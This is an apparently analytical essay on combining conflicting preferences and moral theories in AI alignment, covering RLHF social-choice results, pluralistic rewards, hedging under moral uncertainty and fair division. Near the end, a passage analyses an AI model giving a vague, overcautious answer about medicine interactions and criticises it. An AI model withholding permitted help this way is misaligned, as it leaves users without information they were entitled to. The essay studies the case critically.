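Hollender and Kraiczy apply the same mathematics to written principles, treating each principle as a voter. A reply could then get a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic. They show that more flexible reward models can fail too, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with bounded parameters. For linear rewards, unanimity holds in an idealized setting where the compared replies differ equally often in every direction and always by the same amount, so whether it holds depends on which replies are compared as well as on the model.

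In the table, the mistake does almost no harm because C and C′ are nearly identical. The proofs show that violations are possible, but not how large they are in practice. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) provides some evidence from real raters. It fits a linear reward together with a small correction for each reply, and penalizes the linear part for every unanimous or majority preference it gets wrong. On a dataset with choices from identified raters, the linear part alone had 16.12 percent fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry model. Ordinary fitting therefore violates some of these preferences on real data, but the total combines unanimous and majority preferences, and overruling everyone is much harder to defend than overruling a majority.

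Failing the majority condition can make compromise possible. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank the earlier replies A, M, D, B and 40 percent rank them B, M, D, A. The majority condition requires the rewards to match the larger group's ranking, with A on top. The Borda count selects M, which averages 2 points to A's 1.8. It selects M whenever each group makes up between one third and two thirds of the raters. Ge and colleagues design a rule for linear rewards that meets both of their conditions. Here, if a linear reward could represent the larger group's ranking, their rule would choose A, whatever the other 40 percent preferred.

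### When several answers are acceptable

People may choose different replies even when they find both acceptable. A comparison records only which reply someone prefers, so it can make a mild difference in taste look like a conflict of values.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to judge replies separately instead of choosing between them. There were 107 prompts about locally sensitive matters, with three replies to each, and each reply was judged acceptable or not by three participants. For 85 prompts (79 percent), a majority accepted at least two replies. In one example, both 1957 and 1963 are reasonable answers to a question about Malaysia's independence, because Malaya became independent in 1957 and the larger federation formed in 1963.

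The 79 percent figure depends heavily on how lenient the participants were. They accepted 65 percent of all replies, and if they had done so at random, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved replies. The figure therefore cannot show that the accepted replies reflect distinct cultural outlooks. Chua and colleagues rely on the participants' written reasons to show this.

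It does show that a reply can be acceptable to most people without being the most popular one. If both halves of the raters in the earlier example find M acceptable, choosing it wrongs nobody. If each half accepts only its own favorite, everyone rejects M. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a developer would have to ask raters directly which replies they find acceptable.

### What the raters are there to do

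Whether pooling is a mistake depends on why the developer consults raters. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles: raters may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to judge, provide evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public.

If raters stand in for the designers, disagreement among them is mostly noise, and following the majority is reasonable. The same is often true when raters provide evidence about objective facts, since the majority of a large group is usually right if each member is right more often than not. When raters provide evidence about community standards, the degree of disagreement is part of what the developer wants to know. If raters have authority, the developer needs a moral argument for how it combines their votes. Coyne mentions majority rule as a common default.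 Majority rule is easier to accept when the people who lose one vote have a chance to win others.

He recommends dividing the judgment into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each. A developer might pool judgments of factual accuracy but keep each group's judgments on values separate.

### Separate rewards for separate groups

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) compares one pooled reward model with separate ones in a simulation. The researchers generated 971 comparisons from 60 artificial raters, 20 in each of three groups. One group preferred concise replies, one detailed replies and one technical replies, and members followed their group's preference 80 to 85 percent of the time. For the separate models, a program sorted the comparisons into three clusters without seeing the group labels. The next table shows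 how often the rewards agreed with raters left out of training.

| | One pooled model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Group 0 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Group 1 | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Group 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |

Gopinadh and colleagues had 20 raters in each of the three groups, so their experiment cannot show an effect of group size, although they label group 1 the majority and conclude that pooling lets the majority dominate. The experiment does show that a simple pooled model can serve conflicting groups badly, since its overall result was below the 50 percent expected from guessing. They did not train a language model on the reward models, so we don't know whether either method would have led to compromise replies.

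Once each group has its own reward, the developer can choose explicitly how to combine them. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example like the one above, but without the filler. Half the people value A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half value them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Pooled comparisons split evenly on every pair, so the developer cannot tell from them that B is the compromise. With separate rewards, B wins under Nash welfare, which multiplies the groups' rewards, and under maximin, which maximizes the reward of the worst-off group. Adding the rewards leaves all three tied at 1.

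Maximin gives a tiny group as much protection as a huge one. Suppose one reply is worth 100 points to 98 percent of people and 0 to the rest, while another is worth 5 points to everyone. Maximin selects the second. This may be right when 0 means serious harm, but it takes a lot from the majority when the groups differ only in taste.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies the maximin idea to language models. As Zhong and colleagues describe it, the method learns a mixture of reward models from raters whose groups are not labeled, then trains the language model for the worst-off group. In a small experiment with two preferences, one for positive replies and one for concise ones, the trained model wrote replies that were both. These goals hardly conflict, since a short reply can be very positive. The result is therefore weak evidence about cases where one group's gain is another's loss.

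Separate rewards also bring back the problem of scale. In the Bradley–Terry model, a group whose members choose more consistently gets larger gaps between its rewards. A group that agrees on a choice 85 percent of the time has a gap of 1.73, compared with 1.39 for a group that agrees 80 percent of the time. If the developer adds these rewards, the first group has more influence, even if its members don't care more about the outcome.

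### A separate model for each person

Personalization avoids combining values by giving different users different replies. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on pooled preferences aims at an average user who may not exist, and that the resulting replies satisfy everyone only partly.

Pooling does not always lead to a middle option. Suppose a robot can park anywhere along a 10-meter corridor. Half the people want it at the 2-meter mark, half want it at the 8-meter mark, and each person prefers positions closer to their own mark. If raters compare positions drawn evenly from the whole corridor, the midpoint beats 50% of other positions on average, while each favored mark beats 60%. The fitted reward is therefore highest at the two marks and equal between them, so the robot's choice of mark would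 be arbitrary. If the favored marks are at 4 and 6 meters, every position from 4 to 6 meters ties.

A personalized system would send the robot to 2 meters for one user and 8 meters for another. It can sometimes infer what a user wants without a group label. Gopinadh and colleagues cite one such method, from *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) by Poddar and colleagues, that treats a user's preferences as a hidden variable.

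Gârbacea acknowledges that personalization can trap people in filter bubbles, lock in their current values and make manipulation easier. She proposes letting replies vary only within safety limits that apply to everyone. Developers would still have to set those limits for people who disagree about them. Personalization also can't help when one action affects everybody, as when both groups need the robot at the same time.

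### Voting on whole policies

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) combine people's preferences over complete policies instead of adding up rewards. They describe each policy by how often it leads the agent to take each action in each state. For each person and policy, they estimate the fraction of all possible policies that the person likes less. Doubling someone's reward function does not change these percentiles, so people's rewards do not need to be on a common scale.

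A Borda count over policies chooses the one with the highest average percentile across people. Max-quantile chooses the one whose lowest percentile across people is highest. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy ranks above at least 37 percent of the alternatives for every person, no matter how many people there are or how much they disagree.

In their experiment, an agent guards five warehouses but can check only one at a time. In one version, each of five stakeholders cares about a different warehouse, and the size of each stakeholder's penalties is partly random. The table gives averages over ten runs. The Gini index measures inequality and is 0 when everyone does equally well. Nash welfare is higher when everyone does well.

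| Rule | Gini index | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the sum of rewards | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Help the worst-off stakeholder first | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Borda count over policies | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 |

Maximizing the sum almost ignored one stakeholder, while the two percentile rules treated the stakeholders nearly equally. But Alamdari and colleagues calculated both measures after rescaling each stakeholder's results to run from 0 to 1, which favors rules that ignore the original scale. If larger penalties reflected greater harm, it would make sense to give the stakeholders who face them more protection.

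Choosing a whole policy at once also allows trades between decisions, which an agent misses when it compromises on each decision separately. Alamdari and colleagues show how to implement each rule so that no other policy is better for one stakeholder and at least as good for the rest.

Percentiles over policies can still depend on options that nobody would use, because adding a harmful action changes the set of possible policies. The percentiles also become difficult to calculate as the number of states grows. Alamdari and colleagues sampled 500,000 random policies to estimate them for the warehouse problem, which has only 243 states. A language model can produce far more sequences of words than this method could cover directly.

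## When a compromise is prudent

Hedging between value systems means choosing an option that is slightly bad under all of them to avoid one that might be terrible. The argument for hedging has five premises.

1. The agent does not know which value system is right.
2. Each value system treats some wrong options as worse than others.
3. The middle option is a small loss on every value system, while each extreme option is a large loss on at least one that the agent takes seriously.
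4. The agent can compare losses on different value systems, at least roughly.
5. The agent has to choose now, because it has no cheap way to find out more.

MacAskill and colleagues describe a case where all five seem to hold. Rebecca has equal credence in two views of what makes a life good, one that counts only pleasure and one that counts only self-realization. She can choose a life of decadence, a life of secluded study, or a middle path with one fewer cocktail on the beach than the first and one fewer morning of contemplation than the second. Suppose the middle path loses 1 point out of 100 on either view, while each extreme loses nothing on the view it suits and all 100 on the other. The middle path then has an expected loss of 1 point, and each extreme has an expected loss of 50.

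As in the 0/99/100 example, Rebecca should abandon the middle path only if she is more than 99 percent sure of one view. People are seldom justified in being that confident. MacAskill and colleagues cite psychological research in which people who said they were 98 percent certain of something were wrong about 30 percent of the time. In one study, people who put their chance of error at one in a thousand were wrong 19 percent of the time. The research tested factual judgments, because moral judgments can't be checked against known answers, but there is little reason to expect people to be better calibrated about ethics.

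### Absolute prohibitions

Some moral views don't rank wrong acts by severity. A strict deontologist might hold that causing a death is wrong whatever the consequences. In the double trolley problem, this view forbids diverting the trolley as firmly as pushing the man, so diverting it is no longer a small loss for the deontologist.

If a designer gives forbidden acts a score of minus infinity, their credence-weighted totals are also minus infinity. In the trolley cases, an agent with even one-in-a-billion credence in the prohibition would then never switch or push. If another theory absolutely forbids letting people die, every option totals minus infinity, and the agent cannot use the totals to rank them.

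A large finite penalty has a milder version of the same effect. Suppose five people are on the track and switching scores −K under deontology. Switching beats doing nothing when the credence in utilitarianism is above K/(K + 3). That threshold is 0.25 with the original penalty of 1, but 0.97 with a penalty of 100.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it is arguably right for a moral prohibition to have some influence even when it is unlikely to be correct. Someone who is almost certain of consequentialism might still refuse to kill one person for a slightly greater good. But they also describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects feel nothing. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every human, so their possible suffering counts heavily in a weighted sum even at her very low credence. She therefore devotes nearly all her time and money to insects.

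Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether Heiyau is making a mistake. They cite Nick Beckstead's argument that any rule that avoids such conclusions must be too timid, because an agent following it will sometimes turn down an enormous increase in a possible gain to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. Hedging is easiest to defend when the possible losses are large, but not so large that a negligible credence determines every choice.

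If a theory only ranks options, the agent can't tell whether a compromise is a small loss by that theory. The middle option may come second, but it could be nearly as good as the best option or nearly as bad as the worst.

### When half-measures are worthless

An option halfway between two others can achieve less than half of what either would. Suppose an agent has one budget to spend and equal credence in two theories, with a different cause mattering under each. The next table compares splitting the budget evenly with spending it all on one cause. Fully funding a theory's cause is worth 1 under that theory.

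| Returns to spending | Value of half-funding a cause | Weighted total of an even split | Weighted total of funding one cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing (square root of the share) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Increasing (square of the share) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| All or nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Splitting is a good hedge only in the first row. In the last row it is dominated, because each cause needs the full budget, so splitting wastes the money. For example, half a bridge doesn't help the people who want to cross the river or the people who wanted the money for a hospital.

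Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the same point about James, the donor torn between poverty and animal welfare. Under a weighted sum, splitting his budget is better only if at least one cause has diminishing returns. They observe that many donors are strongly inclined to split even when returns are arguably constant. They conclude that either the returns in these cases aren't constant, or splitting is no better than giving everything to one cause.

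### How much the scale matters

Critics of hedging often object that theories have no common scale, so nobody can say that a loss on one is smaller than a loss on another. This objection is weaker when the compromise is very close to each theory's top-ranked option.

In the 0/99/100 example, with equal credences, the middle option still wins if we multiply one theory's scores by any number between 1/99 and 99. Someone who has no idea what the exact exchange rate between the theories is may still be confident that it lies in that range. For switching in the double trolley problem, with five people on the track, the range is only 1/3 to 3, and a reasonable person could doubt that the true rate, if there is one, falls within it.

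Premise 4 therefore requires only enough agreement about the scale to rule out the exchange rates at which the compromise would lose. An excellent compromise needs much less agreement than a mediocre one.

### Asking before acting

MacAskill and colleagues extend the case of Susan, the doctor with one vial of medicine for a human and a chimpanzee. For $5, she could receive a letter from her future self, who has reflected at length on the moral value of chimpanzee welfare. They think she clearly ought to buy the letter and then act on what she learns.

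Buying the letter is itself a compromise action, because it is not the best option under any view Susan takes seriously. She would do best to keep the $5 and give the whole vial to Anne if chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing, or to Charlotte if it counts fully.

Whether the letter is worth buying depends on how persuasive it might be. Splitting the drug is the best choice whenever Susan's credence that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing is between about 4 and 98 percent, so a letter that raised her credence from 50 to 80 percent would not change her choice. Even learning the truth for certain would raise her expected total only from 73.5 to 75.

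When a compromise is the best available choice, learning which value system is correct is worth exactly the compromise's expected loss. An agent therefore has little reason to ask when the compromise is very good. In the double trolley problem, switching has an expected loss of 1 point at equal credences, equivalent to one death on the utilitarian scale. The agent would choose differently if evidence moved its credence in utilitarianism above 75 percent or below 25 percent. A reliable adviser would be valuable in this case if the agent had time to consult one, but the trolley is already moving.

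Developers can often let an agent pause and ask, an option the trolley problem rules out. An agent that books travel or edits files can usually do this with almost no downside. If it chooses a compromise instead, the argument for hedging doesn't support that choice, even if its scores are balanced.

### Following the most probable theory

An agent can also follow the theory it considers most probable instead of hedging. Philosophers call this rule My Favourite Theory, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended it in 2014. Many people live this way, calling themselves Kantians or utilitarians and trying to act accordingly.

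Its main attraction is that it requires no comparisons between theories. Gustafsson illustrates the difficulty of such comparisons with two forms of utilitarianism, one based on total well-being and the other on average well-being. If one unit of the average counted the same as one unit of the total, the average view would have almost no influence, because in a population of a billion, giving one person one more unit raises the total by 1 and the average by a billionth. Any other exchange rate seems arbitrary.

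Critics answer that My Favourite Theory ignores the stakes. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, someone has 60 percent credence that eating meat is fine and 40 percent credence that it is as bad as cannibalism. This person likes vegetarian food almost as much as meat, so they would lose very little by refraining, but the theory still permits them to eat meat.

Gustafsson points out that this objection assumes we can compare the stakes on two theories, which the rule's defenders deny. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest comparing a decision with the other decisions covered by the same theory instead. On the stricter view, eating meat is among the gravest things a person can do, while on the permissive view the choice of dinner is trivial. The stakes objection therefore makes sense without a shared unit, but turning it into a decision rule still requires some convention about what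 counts as a typical decision.

The rule also depends on how we count theories. Suppose someone has 10 percent credence in utilitarianism and 90 percent in prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. If we split the 90 percent evenly among ten versions of prioritarianism that differ in how much extra weight they give, each has 9 percent. Utilitarianism then becomes the favorite, even if all ten versions agree on what to do.

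Gustafsson and Torpman proposed treating two theories as one only if the agent is certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. That gives a definite way to count theories, but it doesn't help the prioritarian, who may well face such a choice. Gustafsson accepts the result. He argues that if it seems wrong because the ten versions belong together, there is a natural way to group theories, and the rule can use it. He adds that if a theory requires an arbitrary number, that may be a good reason to have less confidence in each version of it.

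Gustafsson has since given up the rule for a different reason, which is that following the favored theory each time can lead to a plan that every theory ranks below an alternative. He argues more broadly that no rule can avoid such plans without comparing theories. When two theories disagree about two options, a rule that doesn't compare them can depend only on which theory has more credence, so it selects that theory's option every time. The rule could avoid this by taking into account options that the agent can no longer reach, but Gustafsson finds it implausible that these should matter. An agent that wants to avoid such plans therefore has a reason to compare theories, even imperfectly.

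My Favourite Theory allows some compromises, because an agent may choose anything its favorite theory permits, and a theory may permit more than its top option. If the favorite theory permits any option that scores at least 90, an agent can choose the 99-point option in the 0/99/100 example and still follow the rule.

### Whether moral doubt matters at all

The philosophers Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman reject hedging more fundamentally. They hold that what a person ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, regardless of the person's doubts about it. They can still agree that Jackson's doctor should prescribe the safe drug, because her doubt is about medicine rather than morality.

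Weatherson's most discussed objection is about motives. A good person wants to help the needy and keep promises. Someone who hedges seems to care instead about "doing the right thing", whatever that turns out to be, which Weatherson considers a kind of fetish.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person can care about both particular virtues and rightness in general. They also note that Weatherson allows people to avoid an act because it might be cowardly or unfair. Suppose one theory counts both compassion and machismo as virtues, while another counts compassion as a virtue and machismo as a vice. A person who can act from either has a reason to choose compassion, based on particular virtues rather than rightness in general. This concession allows a good deal of hedging, including by a doctor who is unsure whether honesty or kindness matters more.

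Harman objects that if doubt can make a wrong act appropriate, then it seems that certainty should too, and a sincere fanatic who commits atrocities would be blameless. MacAskill and colleagues answer that sincerity is not enough. Susan has considered all the evidence and arguments available to her and still cannot tell which view is right, whereas the fanatic has not made an honest effort to find out.

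Sepielli (2017) gives a related answer to Harman, arguing that the relevant probabilities are those the evidence supports, not those a person happens to have. On this view, a hedged choice is a person's best attempt to do what she has objective reason to do. This defense of hedging doesn't cover an AI agent that takes its credences from an opinion survey if the surveyed group is confident in a view that the arguments don't support.

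Another argument starts from self-interest. Weatherson describes Bob, who could visit an art gallery on his way home. Bob knows he won't enjoy the art, but he isn't certain that appreciating beauty has no value for him. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by going straight home, and concludes that doubts about what is good for us need not affect our choices. If he is right, moral doubts need not affect our choices either.

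MacAskill and colleagues reply that a gallery visit takes time that Bob could enjoy in other ways. If he instead had two equally long routes home, one of them past beautiful buildings, it would be sensible to take that one. They add the case of Charlie, who is fairly confident that only pleasure matters. He can plug into a machine that would give him a slightly more pleasant life made up entirely of illusions, with no real friends or achievements. Even if his view is correct, plugging in seems reckless unless he is almost certain of it.

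Hedging could also lead to a regress, because someone who is unsure which theory is true may be equally unsure how to hedge, and then unsure how to handle that doubt. Designers face this problem because the rules for combining theories disagree. With five people on the track and 80 percent credence in utilitarianism, an agent using reward averaging pushes the man, while one using Newberry and Ord's parliament can switch the trolley.

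MacAskill and colleagues suggest that a person move up through the levels of doubt until she reaches a principle she doesn't doubt, then follow it. They note that nobody can hold infinitely many doubts at once. They admit that the suggestion is flawed because it never lets a person act on a principle she somewhat doubts. But every account of rational choice has to stop somewhere, including the view that moral doubt doesn't matter, because a person can doubt that view too.

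The skeptics are right that hedging doesn't make an act right by the standard of the true theory. If utilitarianism is true, an agent that switches in the double trolley problem lets the trolley hit two people when it could have hit one. But a developer who doesn't know which theory is true cannot follow the instruction to train on the true one. Training on a single theory is also a response to doubt, and it is riskier than hedging when the result is a disaster according to the other theories.

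### Hedging and fair division

The argument so far applies when the value systems are rival theories. At most one of them is true, so doing badly by the false ones harms nobody. When the value systems belong to different people, every loss harms someone. A compromise can therefore suit one case and not the other.

| Option | Score on value system A | Score on value system B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
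| Uneven | 95 | 30 | 62.5 |
| Even | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If A and B are theories with equal credence, the uneven option is the better hedge. The agent has no reason to care that B scores lower than A, since only one score will turn out to matter. If A and B are people with equal claims, there is a strong case for the even option, because the uneven one gives B less than a third of what A gets. Someone who thinks only the sum of benefits matters would still choose the uneven option, but that choice relies on a substantive view about fairness.

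A report from the Happier Lives Institute (2022) considers the proposal that a person should divide her resources among the theories she has credence in and use each share as that theory directs. In its example, an investment banker plans to donate most of her lifetime earnings and has 60 percent credence in one theory. If the shares match her credences, that theory gets 60 percent of the money.

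This division is a poor hedge if returns are constant and full funding of each cause is worth 100 points to its own theory on a common scale. Suppose a second theory has the other 40 percent of her credence. Dividing the money has an expected value of 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40, or 52 points, while giving it all to the first cause has an expected value of 60. But if 60 percent of the contributors to a shared fund favored one cause and 40 percent the other, dividing the fund would be an obvious way to respect their claims. The inclination to split that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe may come partly from habits of fairness that make sense between people.

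Lotteries between people differ from lotteries between theories in a similar way. When two people have equal claims to something that can't be shared, a coin toss gives each an equal chance, which many people regard as fair. A coin toss between two theories gives the agent an even chance of acting on the false one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention a possible defense, that if many donors each tossed a coin, their combined money would end up divided. They set it aside because it concerns how donors should coordinate, not how one person should deal with doubt.

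If a theory is proven false, there is no more need to hedge against it. Learning more about a group of people may change what would benefit them, but they still have a claim. A developer who disappoints a group today may also owe it something later, which can't happen with a false theory.

### Agents that guard against the worst cases

In a weighted sum, a 1 percent chance of losing 100 points counts the same as a certain loss of 1 point. A more cautious agent could give extra weight to the theories on which an action does worst. For example, it could average the action's scores over only the part of its credence where the action scores lowest.

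Suppose an agent has 90 percent credence in utilitarianism and 10 percent in deontology, and five people are on the track in the double trolley problem. If the agent averages rewards, it pushes the man, because pushing averages −1.3 and switching averages −1.9. A more cautious agent with the same credences considers only the worst 20 percent of outcomes, weighted by credence. For pushing, these are deontology's −4, with a weight of 10 percent, and utilitarianism's −1, with another 10 percent, which average −2.5. For switching, they are all utilitarianism's −2. The cautious agent therefore switches, and it would do the same if it considered any worst share below 30 percent.

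This kind of caution makes compromise more frequent, but it relies even more on a common scale, because the agent has to decide which theory's score is the worst. The agent can also miss ordinary risks. A gamble with equal chances of scoring 100 and −100 on every theory has an expected score of 0 on each, so it looks as safe as a guaranteed 0. The Nash bargaining rule has the same weakness.

*Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models* (Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar, 2026) applies the idea of expected shortfall to programs that decide on university admissions and loans. Banks use expected shortfall to estimate how much they would lose, on average, in their worst cases.

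They first give each case an ethics score, EJ. It is a weighted sum of features that represent consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and the user chooses the weights. For example, a user who favors consequentialism might choose 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The shortfall over n cases is then

EMS = the minimum over τ of [τ + 1/(1 − θ) × (1/n) × the sum of max(τ − EJ, 0)]

where τ is a threshold below which a case counts as a moral failure, and θ is meant to set the share of worst cases that the measure covers. The training loss is the usual prediction error plus λ × EMS, where λ sets the strength of the moral term.

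As printed, the expression in brackets has no minimum if τ can take any value, because it keeps falling as τ falls. Replacing the first τ with −τ would give the standard measure, but that measure covers the worst 1 − θ of cases, not the worst θ. The formula also divides by zero when θ is 1. The paper reports results for that value, so the program that produced them must have used something different.

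Aijaz and colleagues tested the method on 770 applications for graduate study and 32,582 loan applications. The table shows a neural network's accuracy. In the last row, a fixed moral rule overrode the network's decisions.

| Method | Admissions | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No moral term | 98.30% | 91.94% |
| EMS, θ = 0.05 | 97.38% | 91.03% |
| EMS, θ = 0.08 | 94.11% | 89.01% |
| EMS, θ = 1 | 58.16% | 79.46% |
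| Moral rule overrides the network | 57.86% | 69.46% |

Accuracy here appears to mean agreement with the decisions in the original data. Four of the five classifier types had identical accuracy with the override, as we would expect if the same moral rule replaced their decisions and the program compared the results with those in the data. High accuracy therefore suggests that the moral term changed few decisions, not that it improved them. Aijaz and colleagues expect the override to be the most ethical method, but they don't measure whether it is. The loan result for θ = 1 is also weaker than it looks, because their other figures imply that always predicting the more common outcome would be right about 80 percent of the time.

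The measure guards against the worst cases but not against a very low score from a single theory, because it combines the theories' scores before selecting the low ones. At equal weights, a decision that scores 6 on consequences and −6 on duty averages 0, while one that scores −1 on both averages −1. The measure therefore ranks the second decision lower, although a hedger who feared a serious violation of duty would be more worried about the first. To hedge between theories, the program would have to look for low scores before combining them.

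### Questions to ask about a compromise

The argument's premises and the distinction between theories and people suggest six questions. The table applies them to two cases. The first is switching in the double trolley problem, with five people on the track and equal credences. The second is an AI assistant's vague answer to a user who asks whether two common medicines are safe to take together. The assistant replies that interactions vary and people should be careful. The scores for this answer are the invented ones used earlier to compare a full answer, a refusal and a vague reply.

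| Question | Switching the trolley | The vague answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do the weights represent doubt between theories, or the claims of people? | Doubt between theories | Mostly neither, since the developer wants replies to be both helpful and harmless |
| How much does each value system lose, as a share of the gap between its best and worst options? | 25 percent on each | 58 percent on each |
| How far could the exchange rate between the scales shift before the compromise lost? | By a factor of 3 either way | It loses to the full answer or the refusal at every rate |
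| Does any value system forbid it outright? | Not with these scores, but a strict ban on causing deaths would | Probably not |
| Could the agent ask or wait? | No | Yes, it could ask which medicines, what doses and who will take them |
| Is another option at least as good on every value system and better on one? | No | Probably, a specific answer with the relevant warnings |

Switching is a reasonable hedge if deontology treats it as a minor wrong and the two scales are roughly comparable. Someone who rejects either assumption has good reason to reject the compromise.

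The vague answer is much harder to defend. The user still doesn't know whether the combination is safe and may take it anyway, so the answer may protect nobody. Most of the assistant's doubt is about facts it could learn by asking the user. A guarded answer makes more sense when the assistant cannot ask, a full answer could cause serious harm if misused, and a refusal could also be dangerous, for example if the user has already taken an overdose. Even then, the answer should include whatever is useful and safe for everyone, such as the number of a poison control center.

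## When a compromise is incoherent or can be exploited

A hedge accepts a small loss on each value system to avoid a large loss on one of them. But an agent that rejects an option every value system prefers loses on all of them and gains nothing. Some agents that combine value systems do this in a single decision because they weight the systems differently for different actions. Others do it over a series of trades that each look like an improvement. People who know how an agent combines its values can also deliberately push it into bad choices.

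### A robot that overrules both its theories

In the main example from Szabo and Modgil, a firefighting robot is in a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. It has time to deal with only one of two rooms. The left room holds a large stock of insulin, which many diabetics will need if the blockade lasts. An unconscious patient in the right room will die without help.

The robot has 60 percent credence in act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and 40 percent in two-level utilitarianism, which follows established moral rules where they apply and calculates consequences where they don't. The robot predicts that the blockade will last, so the left room scores higher under both theories. The right room still scores fairly high under two-level utilitarianism, because that theory includes a rule to save lives wherever possible.

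But the robot has little computing power, and its predictions are unreliable. Szabo and Modgil therefore give each theory a reliability factor for each action. Here the factor is 0.1 if the theory's score for the action depends on predicted consequences and 1 if it depends on the rule. For each room, the robot multiplies its credence in each theory by that theory's factor, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

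| | Left room: score | Left room: adjusted credence | Right room: score | Right room: adjusted credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

For the left room, both factors are 0.1, so the credences don't change. For the right room, the products are 0.06 and 0.4, which rescale to 0.13 and 0.87. The robot goes to the right room, even though both theories score the left room one point higher. With the original credences for both rooms, the left room would have scored 2.2 and the right room 1.2.

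Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods can choose an action even when every theory prefers another. Suppose every theory prefers action b to action a, but one theory's score for a is higher than another theory's score for b. If a method gives nearly all the weight to the first theory when scoring a, and to the second when scoring b, a wins. In the robot's case, a is the right room, which two-level utilitarianism gives 3 points, and b is the left room, which act utilitarianism gives only 1.

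They also define a second, more cautious adjustment, which caps each credence at the reliability factor and then rescales. It can also overrule unanimous theories, but with the numbers above, the left room wins by 2.5 to 2.4. The robot's choice therefore depends on which adjustment the designer picks, and Szabo and Modgil don't claim that agents should use either one.

### The comparison with Simpson's paradox

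Szabo and Modgil argue that the result is less troubling than it looks because it is a variation of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. They illustrate this with admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. Women had a higher admission rate than men within each department but a lower rate overall, because they had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

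Suppose an easy department admits 80 percent of women and 70 percent of men, and a hard one admits 30 percent of women and 20 percent of men. If 20 percent of women and 90 percent of men apply to the easy department, and the rest apply to the hard one, the overall admission rates are 40 percent for women and 65 percent for men.

The arithmetic is the same as in the robot's case, but the comparison counts against the robot. To find out whether departments favored men, we should look at the departmental rates, because the overall rate mostly reflects which departments people applied to. If theories correspond to departments, we should trust what the theories agree on rather than the total.

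The combined figures are sometimes the right ones to use. Suppose a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure. Comparing treated and untreated patients with the same final blood pressure would miss the benefit, because the drug changes which group a patient ends up in. The robot's total would be the correct guide for the same reason only if entering the right room made two-level utilitarianism more likely to be true, which it doesn't.

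Weights that vary by action also make the choice depend on where each theory's scale has its zero. Adding one point to both of act utilitarianism's scores doesn't change its preferences, and with constant weights it would raise both rooms' totals equally. But under the robot's adjusted weights, the left room's total rises to 2.8 and the right room's to only 2.74, so the robot goes left.

A designer can account for unreliable forecasts by changing the scores rather than the credences. Suppose that saving the insulin is worth two points less on each theory if the blockade ends soon. If the chance of this is 60 percent, the left room's expected scores fall to −0.2 and 2.8, compared with 0 and 3 for the right room, so both theories favor the right room. Szabo and Modgil may therefore be right that the robot should save the patient, but if so, both theories would favor saving the patient given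 a better forecast. If the chance is below 50 percent, both theories still favor the insulin, and the robot has no good reason to overrule them.

### Agreement for conflicting reasons

Overruling a preference that everyone shares is easier to defend when the parties disagree about the facts. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people share a preference for incompatible reasons. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

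Mongin's own example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a neighbor that is modernizing fast. Some people in the poor country consider their traditional way of life backward, and they want the bridge because they expect it to bring in enough goods and people to end that way of life. The rest love that way of life, and they want the bridge because they expect it to add only a little convenience. The invented numbers below show how each group might reason, with not building the bridge valued at 0.

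| | People who want change | People who want to keep the old ways |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flood of goods and people | 90% | 10% |
| Value of the bridge if it happens | 10 | −20 |
| Value of the bridge if it doesn't | 4 | 4 |
| Expected value of the bridge | 9.4 | 1.6 |

If an outside planner averages the two groups' beliefs and values, a flood has a 50 percent chance and an average value of −5. The bridge then has an expected value of −0.5, so the planner rejects it even though both groups want it. If both groups came to believe the chance was 50 percent, the second group would expect to lose 8 points and would oppose the bridge.

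Mongin concludes that the shared preference gives the planner no reason either to build the bridge or to refuse. He argues that a preference alone is not a reason for anyone else to act. The planner has to rely on people's reasons for their preferences, and here those reasons conflict.

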